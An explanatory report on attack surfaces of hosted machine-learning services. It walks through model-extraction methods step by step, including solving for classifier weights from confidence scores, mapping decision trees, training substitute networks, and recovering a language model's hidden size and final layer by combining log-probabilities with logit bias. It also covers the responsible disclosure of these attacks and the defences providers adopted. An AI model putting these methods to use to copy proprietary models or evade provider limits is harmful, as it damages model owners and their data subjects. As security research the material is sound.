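# Attack surfaces of cloud-hosted machine-learning services: confidence scores, multi-tenant isolation and query monitoring

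## What does a hosted model service expose, and to whom?

A hosted model service, also called machine learning as a service, is a machine-learning model that a company runs on its own computers and other people use over the internet. A customer's program sends a query, such as a photograph or a page of text, and receives an answer, but the customer never holds the model itself. The two main types are classifiers and large language models. A classifier sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam and not spam. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

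Providers have reasons to keep the inside of a model secret. Training is expensive, the training data may include medical records, and a spam filter works less well once spammers know its rules. But the provider sells the model's answers, and every answer depends on the model's secret parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and, through them, on the training data. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) described a tension between the confidentiality of a model and public access to it. (An API, or application programming interface, is the format in which one program sends requests to another.) An outsider can exploit that tension without a stolen password or a software fault, because each answer shows how the model treats one input, and a customer can collect as many answers as their budget allows.

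### The parties

The provider runs the computers, and the model owner holds the rights to the model. They are often the same company. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is both for its own models. On other services, a customer uploads data, the provider's software trains a model on it, and the customer owns the resulting model, which stays on the provider's machines. In 2016, Google and BigML, a smaller machine-learning company, let these customers charge other people for queries. Tramèr and colleagues recorded a minimum price per thousand queries of $0.50 at Google and between $0.10 and $5 at BigML, where it depended on the subscription.

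The paying user sends queries, which may contain the user's own secrets. Most providers serve many customers from the same machines, which is called multi-tenancy, so each customer's work shares hardware or software with that of other tenants. The last party is the network eavesdropper, such as the operator of a public wireless network, who can observe traffic between the customer and the provider. Encryption stops the eavesdropper from reading the traffic but doesn't hide the timing and size of each packet.

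These roles overlap. Anyone who opens an account becomes both a paying user and a potential fellow tenant of everyone else on the service. A company may also buy access to a model and use it to build a product whose users have no account with the provider. The model's owner doesn't always run the platform through which customers reach it. For example, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a notice to developers who use its Claude models, covers accounts on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic's own platform.

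### One query, from end to end

Suppose a customer's program asks a language model to summarise a contract. The program puts the text and some settings into a request, encrypts it and sends it to the provider's gateway, the computer that receives requests from outside. An eavesdropper can note when the request was sent and roughly how long it was. The gateway decrypts the request, checks which account it came from, applies any limits and starts billing. From then on, the provider can see the contract, the settings, the account and the time of the request.

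A scheduler then assigns the work to a processor and sets when it will run. It commonly puts queries from several customers into one batch, because the graphics processors that run large models can do many similar calculations together in little more time than one takes. The user sees only the delay, which depends partly on what other people are doing. Some scheduling choices are explicit, however. For example, the request format in OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lets the customer ask for a particular service tier, and the reply includes the tier that handled the request.

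As the model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results in memory, in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Many prompts open with the same long instructions, so providers often keep some of these results between requests in a prompt cache, which saves money and time. OpenAI's replies include a usage record with the number of prompt tokens that came from the cache, and the first word of a reply tends to arrive sooner when the prompt is cached. Whether one tenant can use that speed to learn about another's prompts depends on how the provider divides its caches.

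The service usually streams its answer a few characters at a time. The size of each piece depends on the text in it, so an eavesdropper who cannot read the text can still see the pattern of lengths. This is a side channel, which leaks information through timing, memory use or traffic size rather than through the answer itself. OpenAI pads its streamed pieces with random characters by default to reduce this risk, but customers who trust their network can turn the padding off to save bandwidth.

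Part of this exposure comes from customers sharing hardware. Providers pool specialised processors because they cost nearly as much idle as busy. One customer's queries arrive in bursts, so a machine reserved for that customer would sit idle between them, while a shared pool can run other customers' work in the gaps. Dedicated hardware keeps other customers off the machine, but someone has to pay for the idle hours.

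The provider sees every query but not its purpose. Ten thousand photographs of dogs may come from an animal charity sorting its archive or from a rival who will train a copy of the model on the labels, and the two sets of requests could be identical. User identity is also weak evidence. OpenAI invites companies that build on its models to attach a stable identifier for each end user, to help it find people who break its rules, but the field is optional, the companies fill it in themselves, and OpenAI recommends scrambling the user's name or email address first. Providers therefore rely on the pattern of queries, and later sections examine the results.

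### Labels, scores and text

The least informative answer is a bare label. Under label-only access, a photograph goes in and the word "dog" comes out. Most models compute a good deal more than that on the way. A typical classifier first produces a logit for each category, a raw number that may be positive or negative and has no fixed scale. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. With $z_i$ for the logit of category $i$ and $p_i$ for its probability,

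$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to one. These results are the confidence scores. For a photograph that might show a dog, a wolf or a fox, the scores could be as follows.

| | Dog | Wolf | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Exponential of the logit | 7.389 | 2.718 | 1.105 |
| Confidence score | 0.659 | 0.242 | 0.099 |
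| Log-probability | −0.417 | −1.417 | −2.317 |

The last row holds the natural logarithms of the scores. Each log-probability equals the corresponding logit in the first row minus 2.417, the logarithm of the total. Log-probabilities therefore reveal the exact differences between logits. The only information they omit is a constant shared by all categories, and adding the same constant to every logit would not change the scores.

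If someone alters the photograph slightly, the logit for "dog" might drop from 2.0 to 1.9, which lowers its score from 0.659 to 0.636. The label stays the same, so a user with label-only access learns only that the alteration was too small to change the label. A user who sees scores can measure how strongly the model reacts to each small alteration, which is why so much of the research on copying models begins with scores.

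A language model performs the same calculation at every step, with the tokens in its vocabulary as the categories, and then picks a token, often with some randomness. The user may receive only the text, but some services also return log-probabilities. OpenAI's chat format has an option that returns them for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. If the token the model picked is outside the top 20, its log-probability is given as −9999. The same format also lets users change the logits through a setting called logit bias, which adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any token the user selects before the model picks.

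Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and it may be more useful than the answer to anyone hoping to train a rival model, because it contains the intermediate steps.

### What an outsider may want

Attacks on a hosted model have different goals. In model extraction, an outsider uses queries to rebuild the model's parameters or to train a copy that behaves like it. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, a routine technique that becomes a form of extraction when the original model's owner has not agreed to it. In model inversion, the attacker uses outputs to recover private inputs, either features of the training data or, with a language model, a prompt that the operator has hidden from users. In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn only whether one particular record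 was in the training data, which can be damaging by itself. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a man's record was in the set also learns his diagnosis.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies extraction as a model-to-model attack, and inversion and membership inference as model-to-data attacks. The two types are connected because an outsider who has extracted a good copy can study it without query charges or monitoring by the provider, then use it to try to recover information about the training data. Tramèr and colleagues had already listed privacy attacks among the motives for extraction, along with avoiding query charges and evading spam, malware or fraud filters.

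How good a copy is depends on what the outsider wants it for. Accuracy is how often a model is right, and fidelity is how often the copy gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. Suppose a spam filter classifies 90 of 100 test messages correctly. A copy that reproduces all its answers, including the ten mistakes, has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. Another model that classifies every message correctly has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity. The second model is the better product, but the first is more useful to a spammer looking for messages that the original filter wrongly lets through.

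A copy's measured fidelity also depends on the inputs used to test it. Tramèr and colleagues measured how often the copy and the original disagreed, both on test data resembling the model's training data and on inputs drawn uniformly at random from everything the model could accept. They found that 10,000 random inputs were enough for a stable estimate of the second measure. A copy can do well on the first measure and badly on the second if it has learned little about how the original handles unusual inputs.

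### From 2016 to 2026

When Tramèr and colleagues surveyed machine-learning services, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence scores with the label. Among the products they reviewed, only PredictionIO, an open-source framework, did not. Several accepted queries with some inputs left blank, and BigML supplied the range, mean and standard deviation of each input feature in the training data. Google did not disclose its training algorithm, but it still returned the scores, and for simple models those were enough to work out the parameters by solving equations.

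Language-model services have since restricted access to these scores, though unevenly. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities from the GPT-6 family only with the model's reasoning turned off. GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna allow reasoning to be turned off, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so the scores remain available mainly on the cheaper models. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also cannot run without reasoning, so they would not provide log-probabilities if the same restriction applies to them. Anthropic lists the log-probabilities field as always empty for developers who call Claude through OpenAI's software library.

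In July 2025 Google introduced log-probabilities for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for developers, and promoted them for tasks such as confident classification. Users later found that requests which had worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 now returned an error. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether this was a bug or a decision, and was told that the 3.X models no longer returned log-probabilities and that this was intended. The reply gave no reason. Fear of copying and a wish for a simpler product are both plausible. For a newer Google interface that also lacks the option, another user, LossFunctionary, was told in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that the reason was simplicity.

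Anthropic and OpenAI both give protection against distillation as a reason for their limits on reasoning traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models replaced it with a summary, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Under Anthropic's current rules, described in *Thinking*, newer models omit even the summary unless the developer asks for it, a separate model writes the summary, and no setting returns the original. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and offers an optional summary, but reports the exact number of reasoning tokens. Both companies can give the customer an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the customer cannot read but sends back with the next message so that the model can continue from where it stopped. Both also restrict who may reuse this copy. On several of its newest models,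 Anthropic accepts it only from the account that created it or a linked account.

These restrictions do not apply to whoever runs the model. OpenAI has also published the parameters of its gpt-oss models, so anyone can host them and see the raw reasoning in full. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises hosts not to show that reasoning to end users, partly because it could reveal the host's instructions to the model.

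Classifiers have changed much less. Amazon's service for custom image models still returns a numeric confidence with each label, and Amazon's text classifier returns a floating-point score for each label it assigns to a document. Callers of the image service can even set the minimum confidence, from 0 to 100, that a label needs to be returned. A developer can set it high to keep results tidy, but someone studying the model can set it to zero and collect the low-confidence labels too.

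## How do confidence scores let an outsider copy a classifier?

An outsider can copy the simplest classifiers with school algebra. Logistic regression, which every service that Tramèr and colleagues reviewed in 2016 supported, sorts inputs into two classes. It multiplies each of the input's $d$ features by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability:

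$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of features and $w$ the list of weights. The attacker wants $w$ and $b$, and gets at them by converting each score into log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one class divided by the probability of the other. This undoes the formula:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+b$$

The attacker chose $x$ and the service supplied $p$, so each answer gives a linear equation whose only unknowns are the $d$ weights and $b$. The attacker can solve for these $d+1$ unknowns with $d+1$ queries, as long as no equation follows from the others.

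Suppose a model has two features, with $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=0.5$. An attacker who knows only that it is a logistic regression sends three inputs.

| Input | Score returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | $b = 0.5$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | $w_1 + b = 2.5$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | $w_2 + b = -0.5$ |

The top row gives $b$, and subtracting $b$ from the other two rows gives the weights, 2 and −1. The attacker can then work out that the input (1, 1) would score 0.8176 without paying for the query. Although the scores have only four decimal places, they determine each parameter to within 0.001. If the service had returned only labels, the attacker would have seen yes, yes and no, which fit infinitely many models.

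Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on a range of two-class data sets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and every copy agreed with its original on all the inputs they tested. At Google's prices, that came to less than ten cents. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not the amount of training data, so a model trained on a million records takes no more queries to copy than one trained on a hundred with the same features. The attacker can also send all the queries in a single batch, because no input depends on an earlier answer.

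A classifier with $c$ classes has $c(d+1)$ unknowns, but each query also returns $c$ scores. Tramèr and colleagues solved these larger systems of equations numerically. Their program started with arbitrary parameters and adjusted them until the copy's scores matched the ones it had collected, much as in ordinary training. They tested this on a five-class, 530-parameter model trained on Adult, a public data set of 48,842 personal records. A copy built from 265 queries agreed with the original on 99.96% of the test data, and one built from 530 queries agreed on all of it.

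Small neural networks take more queries to copy because the search for their parameters can settle on values that fit fairly well but are wrong. One network trained on the same data had 2,225 parameters and a hidden layer, a row of 20 intermediate units between the inputs and the scores. With one query for every two parameters, the copy agreed with the original on 98.17% of the test data and 94.32% of random inputs. With five queries per parameter, it agreed on 99.96% and 99.99%.

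### Finding the paths in a decision tree

Equation solving fails on decision trees. A tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether the loan is above a certain sum or whether the applicant owns a home, and ends at a leaf, which holds a label and a confidence score. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same score, so most small changes to the input don't affect the score, and there is no smooth formula to solve. But if each leaf has a different score, the score identifies which leaf the input reached.

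Tramèr and colleagues illustrated their path-finding attack with a tree that uses two features, a size between 0 and 100 and a colour. The attacker first sends size 50 and red, and notes the score. The attacker then sends red with sizes 0 and 100 and gets two new scores, so the tree must split on size on each side of 50. Repeatedly halving the gaps locates these boundaries at 40 and 60. Trying each colour at size 50 shows which ones lead to the same leaf. The attacker now has the complete rule for one leaf (red, with a size above 40 and no more than 60), and each new score found along the way marks another leaf to explore.

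The attack on a decision tree is weakest when leaves share a label and confidence score, because the attacker can move from one leaf to another without noticing. One public spam-detection tree had 219 leaves but only 78 distinct combinations of label and score, and the copy agreed with it on just 87.20% of the test data.

Incomplete inputs largely solved this problem for the attacker. When a query left out a feature that BigML's tree needed, the tree stopped at that test, and the service returned the label and score for that point along with the name of the missing feature. An attacker could therefore send an empty query to learn which feature the tree tested first, fill that one in, and work down layer by layer. On the spam tree, this raised agreement to 99.70% and cut queries from 42,324 to 21,808. On a tree of tax patterns, where all 318 leaves had different tags, both methods copied the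 tree perfectly, but incomplete inputs cut queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

### The tests on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues then attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on live services. The three copies below matched their originals on every input tested.

| Service and model | Queries | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds | $0.07 |
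| Amazon, Adult | 1,485 | 149 seconds | $0.15 |
| BigML, credit decision tree | 1,150 | 631 seconds | Set by the model's owner |

The digits model has 64 features and ten classes, so it has $10 \times 65 = 650$ unknowns and took 650 queries to copy. The Adult model took more work because Amazon transformed the inputs before passing them to the model. One step sorted each numeric feature into bins. To find the edges of the bins, the attackers varied one feature at a time until the score jumped. Since Amazon had placed the edges so that each bin held an equal share of the training data, the attackers also learned something about that data. Incomplete inputs helped here too, because Amazon treated a missing feature as zero, so a query with a single feature filled in gave an equation with a single unknown. The documentation omitted some of the other steps, so the attackers guessed them, built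 a copy based on the guess and checked whether it matched.

The attackers chose the models, which were small, but the attacks used only the services' ordinary interfaces. Anyone who expected to need more than 1,150 predictions from the BigML tree would have saved money by copying it.

Amazon has since stopped updating its service and accepting new users, according to AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning?*, and now directs developers to its newer platform, SageMaker AI. BigML is still in business. Its year-end post, *2025* (2025), promoted the platform to companies by emphasizing its interpretable models, and in 2026 its blog graded the company's Oscar predictions.

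### Training a substitute

Equation solving works only when the model has a known form and few unknown parameters. Image classifiers have millions of parameters. When Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tried Tramèr and colleagues' approach on them in *Knockoff Nets*, the copies did no better than chance.

Their own method gives up on the original's parameters. The attacker collects images, sends them to the service, keeps the scores and trains a separate network to produce the same scores. Training minimises the cross-entropy

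$$L = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$$

where $p_k$ is the service's score for category $k$ and $q_k$ is the copy's. For any one image, $L$ is smallest when the two sets of scores are equal. The attacker doesn't need to know how the original works, what its designers trained it on or even what its categories mean.

Orekondy and colleagues built four classifiers to attack, which identified general objects, 200 bird species, indoor scenes and five grades of diabetic eye disease. They queried these with 60,000 images drawn at random from large public collections that had little to do with some of the tasks. The copies reached between 81% and 96% of the originals' accuracy. Only about 1% of the bird species had a matching category in ImageNet, one of the two collections, yet the copy trained on ImageNet pictures identified 68.0% of test birds correctly, against 76.5% for the original. The eye-disease copy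 did worst, with an accuracy of about 47% against the original's 58.1%.

To save queries, Orekondy and colleagues also tried using the scores received so far to choose which kinds of image to send next. When the pool included bird photographs, this method matched the results of 60,000 randomly chosen queries with only 10,000, but it gained little with unrelated pools. They also reported that a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service can cost as little as $30.

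However, their attack was easier because both the originals and the copies began as networks already trained on ImageNet, so the attacker had to copy only the specialised skill the originals learned afterwards. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) pointed out this assumption and another, that the service always returns a full set of scores. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports that follow-up tests found the method effective even across different network designs, provided both sides used pre-trained networks.

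In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) tested how much an attacker could gain from a very large model. The model had 193 million parameters and was trained on a billion Instagram images. They trained one network on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures with the dataset's own labels, and another on the same pictures with the large model's scores. The correct category was among the network's top five guesses 93.70% of the time with the ordinary labels and 94.26% with the scores. The large model reached 97.2%. The scores therefore passed on some of the benefit of the private images, but most of the gap to the large model remained.

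Their more worrying result is that an attacker can make a fairly accurate copy with few queries. An attacker often has far more images than paid answers, and semi-supervised learning, a family of training methods that also learns from unlabelled examples, can use the rest. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, 250 queries and ordinary training produced a copy with 53.35% accuracy. A semi-supervised method raised this to 87.98% with the same 250 queries, compared with 95.75% for the original. The attacker in this test had the original's training images without their labels, and few real attackers would have those images.

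### How much scores add to labels

A copy trained only on the label learns that the photograph in the earlier example shows a dog, while one trained on the scores also learns that this dog looks rather like a wolf. The difference should matter most for images that belong to none of the categories. A bird classifier given a photograph of a kitchen must still output a species. That label reveals very little, but the 200 scores describe how the model responds to the kitchen's shapes and colours.

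The measured advantage of having confidence scores varies a good deal. Using unrelated images and 256 categories, Orekondy and colleagues found that a copy trained on labels alone was 76% to 84% as accurate as one trained on full scores.

Gong, Chen and colleagues, in *INVERSENET* (2021), found much less benefit from scores. Their attack builds a rough copy of the classifier, then trains a second network to reconstruct images from the service's answers. This network produces an average-looking picture for each category, closer to the private training data than public images are, and the attacker sends variations of these pictures as further queries. With 10,000 queries, the copy of a traffic-sign classifier agreed with the original on 86.1% of test images when the attacker received only labels and 89.3% when the attacker received scores. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 75.4% and 77.8%. The attack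 used scores only to build the rough copy, which may be why the scores helped so little. It also worked on a commercial product, Alibaba Cloud's pornography filter, where 5,000 queries gave 80.53% agreement on a choice of three labels.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, found that scores gave the attacker no advantage over labels. They gave the attacker 25,000 images of the same kind as the original's training data, spread over 100 categories. Copies trained on scores reached about 60% accuracy, as did a copy trained on labels, compared with 64.0% for the original. The three experiments used different networks and data, so they don't isolate a cause, but they are consistent with the explanation that scores reduce the number of queries an attacker needs, which matters less when the attacker has plenty of well-matched images.

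### Why substitutes fall short of exact copies

More queries do not turn a substitute into an exact copy. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with a classifier for pictures of clothing, giving the attacker the original classifier's training images. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4% of test images but only 60.2% of random inputs. Training starts from random parameters and uses the examples in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Even when the attacker reused the original's random choices, agreement on the test images rose only to 93.7%.

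To make exact copies, Jagielski and colleagues went back to solving for the parameters. Their attack works on networks with one hidden layer of a common type of unit, whose output is zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. If the attacker moves the network's input steadily in one direction, the logits also follow straight lines, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. The attacker finds a bend and measures the slopes on both sides of it. The difference between the slopes comes from that one unit, so the attacker can use it to work out the unit's weights except for their sign, which takes a further step. Once the attacker has the whole hidden layer, they can solve for the final layer with ordinary linear algebra.

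This recovers the weights exactly, but the service has to return logits as 64-bit numbers, which are far more detailed than a typical confidence score. No method can copy every network this way. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some networks respond only to a tiny fraction of possible inputs, which the attacker must find by trial. With 30 hidden units and ordinary 8-bit pixels, that can take about $10^{24}$ queries. Practical networks are usually easier to copy, and later work has copied small ones without scores. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) reached over 98% agreement from labels alone on networks with 16 units per layer.

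### Image generators and newer attacks

The biggest recent change is the source of the queries. Attackers without suitable images used to have to train an image generator from scratch during the attack. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) noted that this took millions of queries, compared with thousands for Knockoff Nets. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) instead made the query images with a diffusion model, the type of generator behind many AI image tools. With confidence scores from 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10, its copy reached 88.8% accuracy, against 93.9% for the original. Five older generator-based methods scored between 10.7% and 13.4% with the same number of queries, barely above guessing. On a ten-category subset of ImageNet, the copy reached 83.9% with 1,000 queries, against 92.2% for the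 original. Both data sets show everyday things that image generators can easily draw, so a classifier of faults in turbine blades, for example, would probably be harder to copy this way.

Otherwise, the standard methods are still in use. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) used Knockoff Nets and plain training on returned scores as its two attacks. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) also trained a substitute on the original's outputs, with a budget of only 500 queries. There was little left to improve for the small models of 2016, which worked on tables of loan or income data, because equation solving and path finding already copied many of them perfectly for a few cents.

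Real attackers may be less interested in classifiers than researchers are. Wang and colleagues ran their broadest tests on image classifiers, but acknowledged that documented copying campaigns increasingly target language models.

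## What do log-probabilities reveal about a language model's internals?

Language models have billions of parameters, too many to recover by the equation solving that worked on small classifiers. But their final layer is a matrix multiplication, and in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered that layer from two models on OpenAI's public service.

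The earlier layers turn a prompt into a hidden state, a list of $h$ numbers. The final layer multiplies this hidden state by a matrix $W$ to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary. $W$ has a row of $h$ weights for each token. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden state. For example, Meta's LLaMA models have hidden sizes between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000.

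Suppose an outsider sends $n$ prompts, gets back all $l$ logits for each, and writes the lists side by side as the columns of a matrix $Q$. If $H$ holds the $n$ hidden states in the same order, then

$$\underset{l\times n}{Q} = \underset{l\times h}{W}\;\underset{h\times n}{H}$$

Each column of $Q$ is a weighted sum of the columns of $W$, with weights given by one hidden state. Since $W$ has only $h$ columns, the rank of $Q$ is at most $h$, however many prompts the outsider sends. The rank is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others.

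For example, a toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden size of two produces the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1) for three prompts.

| Token | Row of $W$ | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| bird | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| horse | (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | −3 |

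The outsider sees only the logits. In every row, the logit for prompt 3 equals the logit for prompt 2 minus the logit for prompt 1, so the third prompt adds no independent information. Any further prompt would also give a linear combination of the first two columns. Five logits could vary in five independent ways, but these vary in only two because the model's hidden size is two.

### Reading the hidden size and the layer

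Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent patterns and gives the size of each one, its singular value. About $h$ of these values are large, and the rest are tiny and come from rounding. The attacker sorts the values and looks for the sharpest drop. With Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose hidden size is 2,048, slightly more than 2,048 prompts were enough, and the drop came at the 2,047th value.

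Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models, the largest of which was LLaMA 65B, and found the hidden size to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, the method found 757 instead of 768. They traced this to the model effectively using only 757 of its dimensions.

The same decomposition also yields the final layer, but with an ambiguity that more queries cannot remove. For any invertible $h \times h$ matrix $G$,

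$$WH = (WG)(G^{-1}H)$$

In the toy model, doubling the first number in every row of $W$ and halving the first number in every hidden state would leave all the logits the same. The attacker therefore recovers $WG$ without knowing $G$. To check the result on the open models, the researchers found the $G$ that best aligned the stolen matrix with the real one. The typical error in a weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix.

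### From a few log-probabilities to every logit

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned every logit. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users add a logit bias to tokens of their choice. Users could combine the two features to recover the other logits.

To learn the logit of an unlikely token $i$, the attacker adds a large bias $B$ to it, which pushes it into the top five alongside the token $R$ that was already most likely. Log-probabilities preserve the differences between logits, so the attacker can compare the two tokens and subtract the bias. With $y$ for a returned log-probability and $z$ for an original logit,

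$$z_i - z_R = (y_i - y_R) - B$$

For prompt 1 in the toy model, "fish" is the most likely token, with a logit of 3, and "bird" is the least likely, with a logit of 0. Adding a bias of 10 to "bird" puts it 7 above "fish". Subtracting the bias from that 7 gives the true difference, −3. The attacker gets every logit relative to a reference token, which is enough because subtracting the same token's logit from all the others cannot raise the rank.

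With five log-probabilities per answer, one serves as the reference and the other four give new logits, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. An attacker who wants only the hidden size $h$ can collect the logits of a subset of more than $h$ tokens. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries further by using the bias to force the model to repeat one token many times. Each repetition lengthened the text the model had read, so a single query returned logits for several different prompts.

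Hiding the log-probabilities slows the attack but does not stop it. The attacker can raise a token's bias until the model picks it, and the bias needed shows how far the token's logit was below the top one. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit and recovered about 18 bits of precision, compared with a quarter of a query and 23 bits when log-probabilities were available.

### What it cost and what was left

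OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models and confirmed that the hidden sizes were exactly right.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

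The researchers extracted the final layer of only two models, ada and babbage, for $16 in total. The widely quoted estimate of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 is for the instruct version, and the chat version would have cost about four times as much.

The attack left nearly all of each network secret. In LLaMA 7B, a final layer of 32,000 by 4,096 weights holds about 131 million of roughly seven billion parameters, or less than 2%. In LLaMA 65B the share is about 0.4%. The final layer cannot generate text without the layers that produce the hidden state, and the attack cannot recover those layers because their non-linear steps break the argument about rank. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer, although the hidden size gives some indication of a model's total size. They worried that someone might extend the attack, and left open whether it was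 more dangerous than ordinary distillation.

### Disclosure and defences

The researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), dates the idea to 2020. They saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial services. They built a working attack in November and notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its service after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The researchers deleted the data they had taken and, at OpenAI's request, did not publish the GPT-3.5 sizes.

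Both companies limited queries that combined log-probabilities with logit bias. Access to both had made the attack about ten times cheaper, so the limits made it more expensive but did not prevent it. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, and its service was not vulnerable.

Removing logit bias would have been simpler, but developers use it to constrain a model's output or to imitate fine-tuning (further training on specialised data). Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of banned tokens, which would preserve some of those uses. Adding noise to the logits would also block the attack, but might make the model less useful. A provider could limit the number of queries with logit bias for any one prompt, but an attacker could spread them over many accounts. To catch this, the provider would have to pool every customer's queries, which creates a privacy risk.

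Other defences change the model. A non-linear step inside the final layer would defeat the attack, but the number of weights in the extra layer would grow with the square of the vocabulary size. It takes fewer resources to widen the final layer after training with small fake weights and feed them random noise. This method made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024. An attacker would then get the wrong hidden size, while the model's predictions would barely change.

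Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness but were less inclined to close it. They argued that a competitor could do little with a hidden size, while customers could use the leak to check what a provider was serving. They also doubted that higher prices would protect a model for long, because the main expense is mapping the set of outputs the model can produce, which they call its image. An attacker who has the image needs only about $h$ logits from a new answer to calculate all the others. For a model resembling GPT-3.5, they estimated that this cuts the queries per answer from 20,000 to 800. One person could publish the image for others to use, though it would go out of date when the provider retrained the final layer.

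Finlayson and colleagues also tried the method on gpt-3.5-turbo, using nearly 6,000 sets of outputs. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, but they guessed that the true embedding size was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted answers can only raise the estimate. From this they inferred that the model used about seven billion parameters for each token. OpenAI confirmed the correct size to Carlini's team but not to the public, so the guess remains unverified.

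### Recognising a model by its outputs

A model's image, the set of outputs it can produce, works as a signature because two models with different final layers almost never have the same one. Finlayson and colleagues compared an output from one checkpoint of Pythia-70M with the images of several Pythia models, including the checkpoints just before and after. The output fitted only the image of the checkpoint that produced it. An auditor could use the same test to catch a company selling access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use, even if the company had added a hidden prompt to disguise it. A little fine-tuning would evade the test, so a failure to match doesn't rule out that the company is using the model.

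A customer who keeps records of the image can also tell roughly what a provider has changed. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the image does not, the provider has edited a hidden prompt or retrained only earlier layers. If the whole image changes, the provider has probably fine-tuned the full model. A change confined to a few dimensions suggests LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with little compute by adding a small correction to the existing weights. Finlayson and colleagues left an efficient test for this to later work.

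Log-probabilities can also show whether a model has changed, at far lower cost. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, partly because other customers' queries in the same batch affect the arithmetic, so the test compares averages over repeated requests. On 290 altered versions of five open models, a changed model scored higher than an unchanged one about 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a test based on algebra questions. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year, against $332 for the algebra test.

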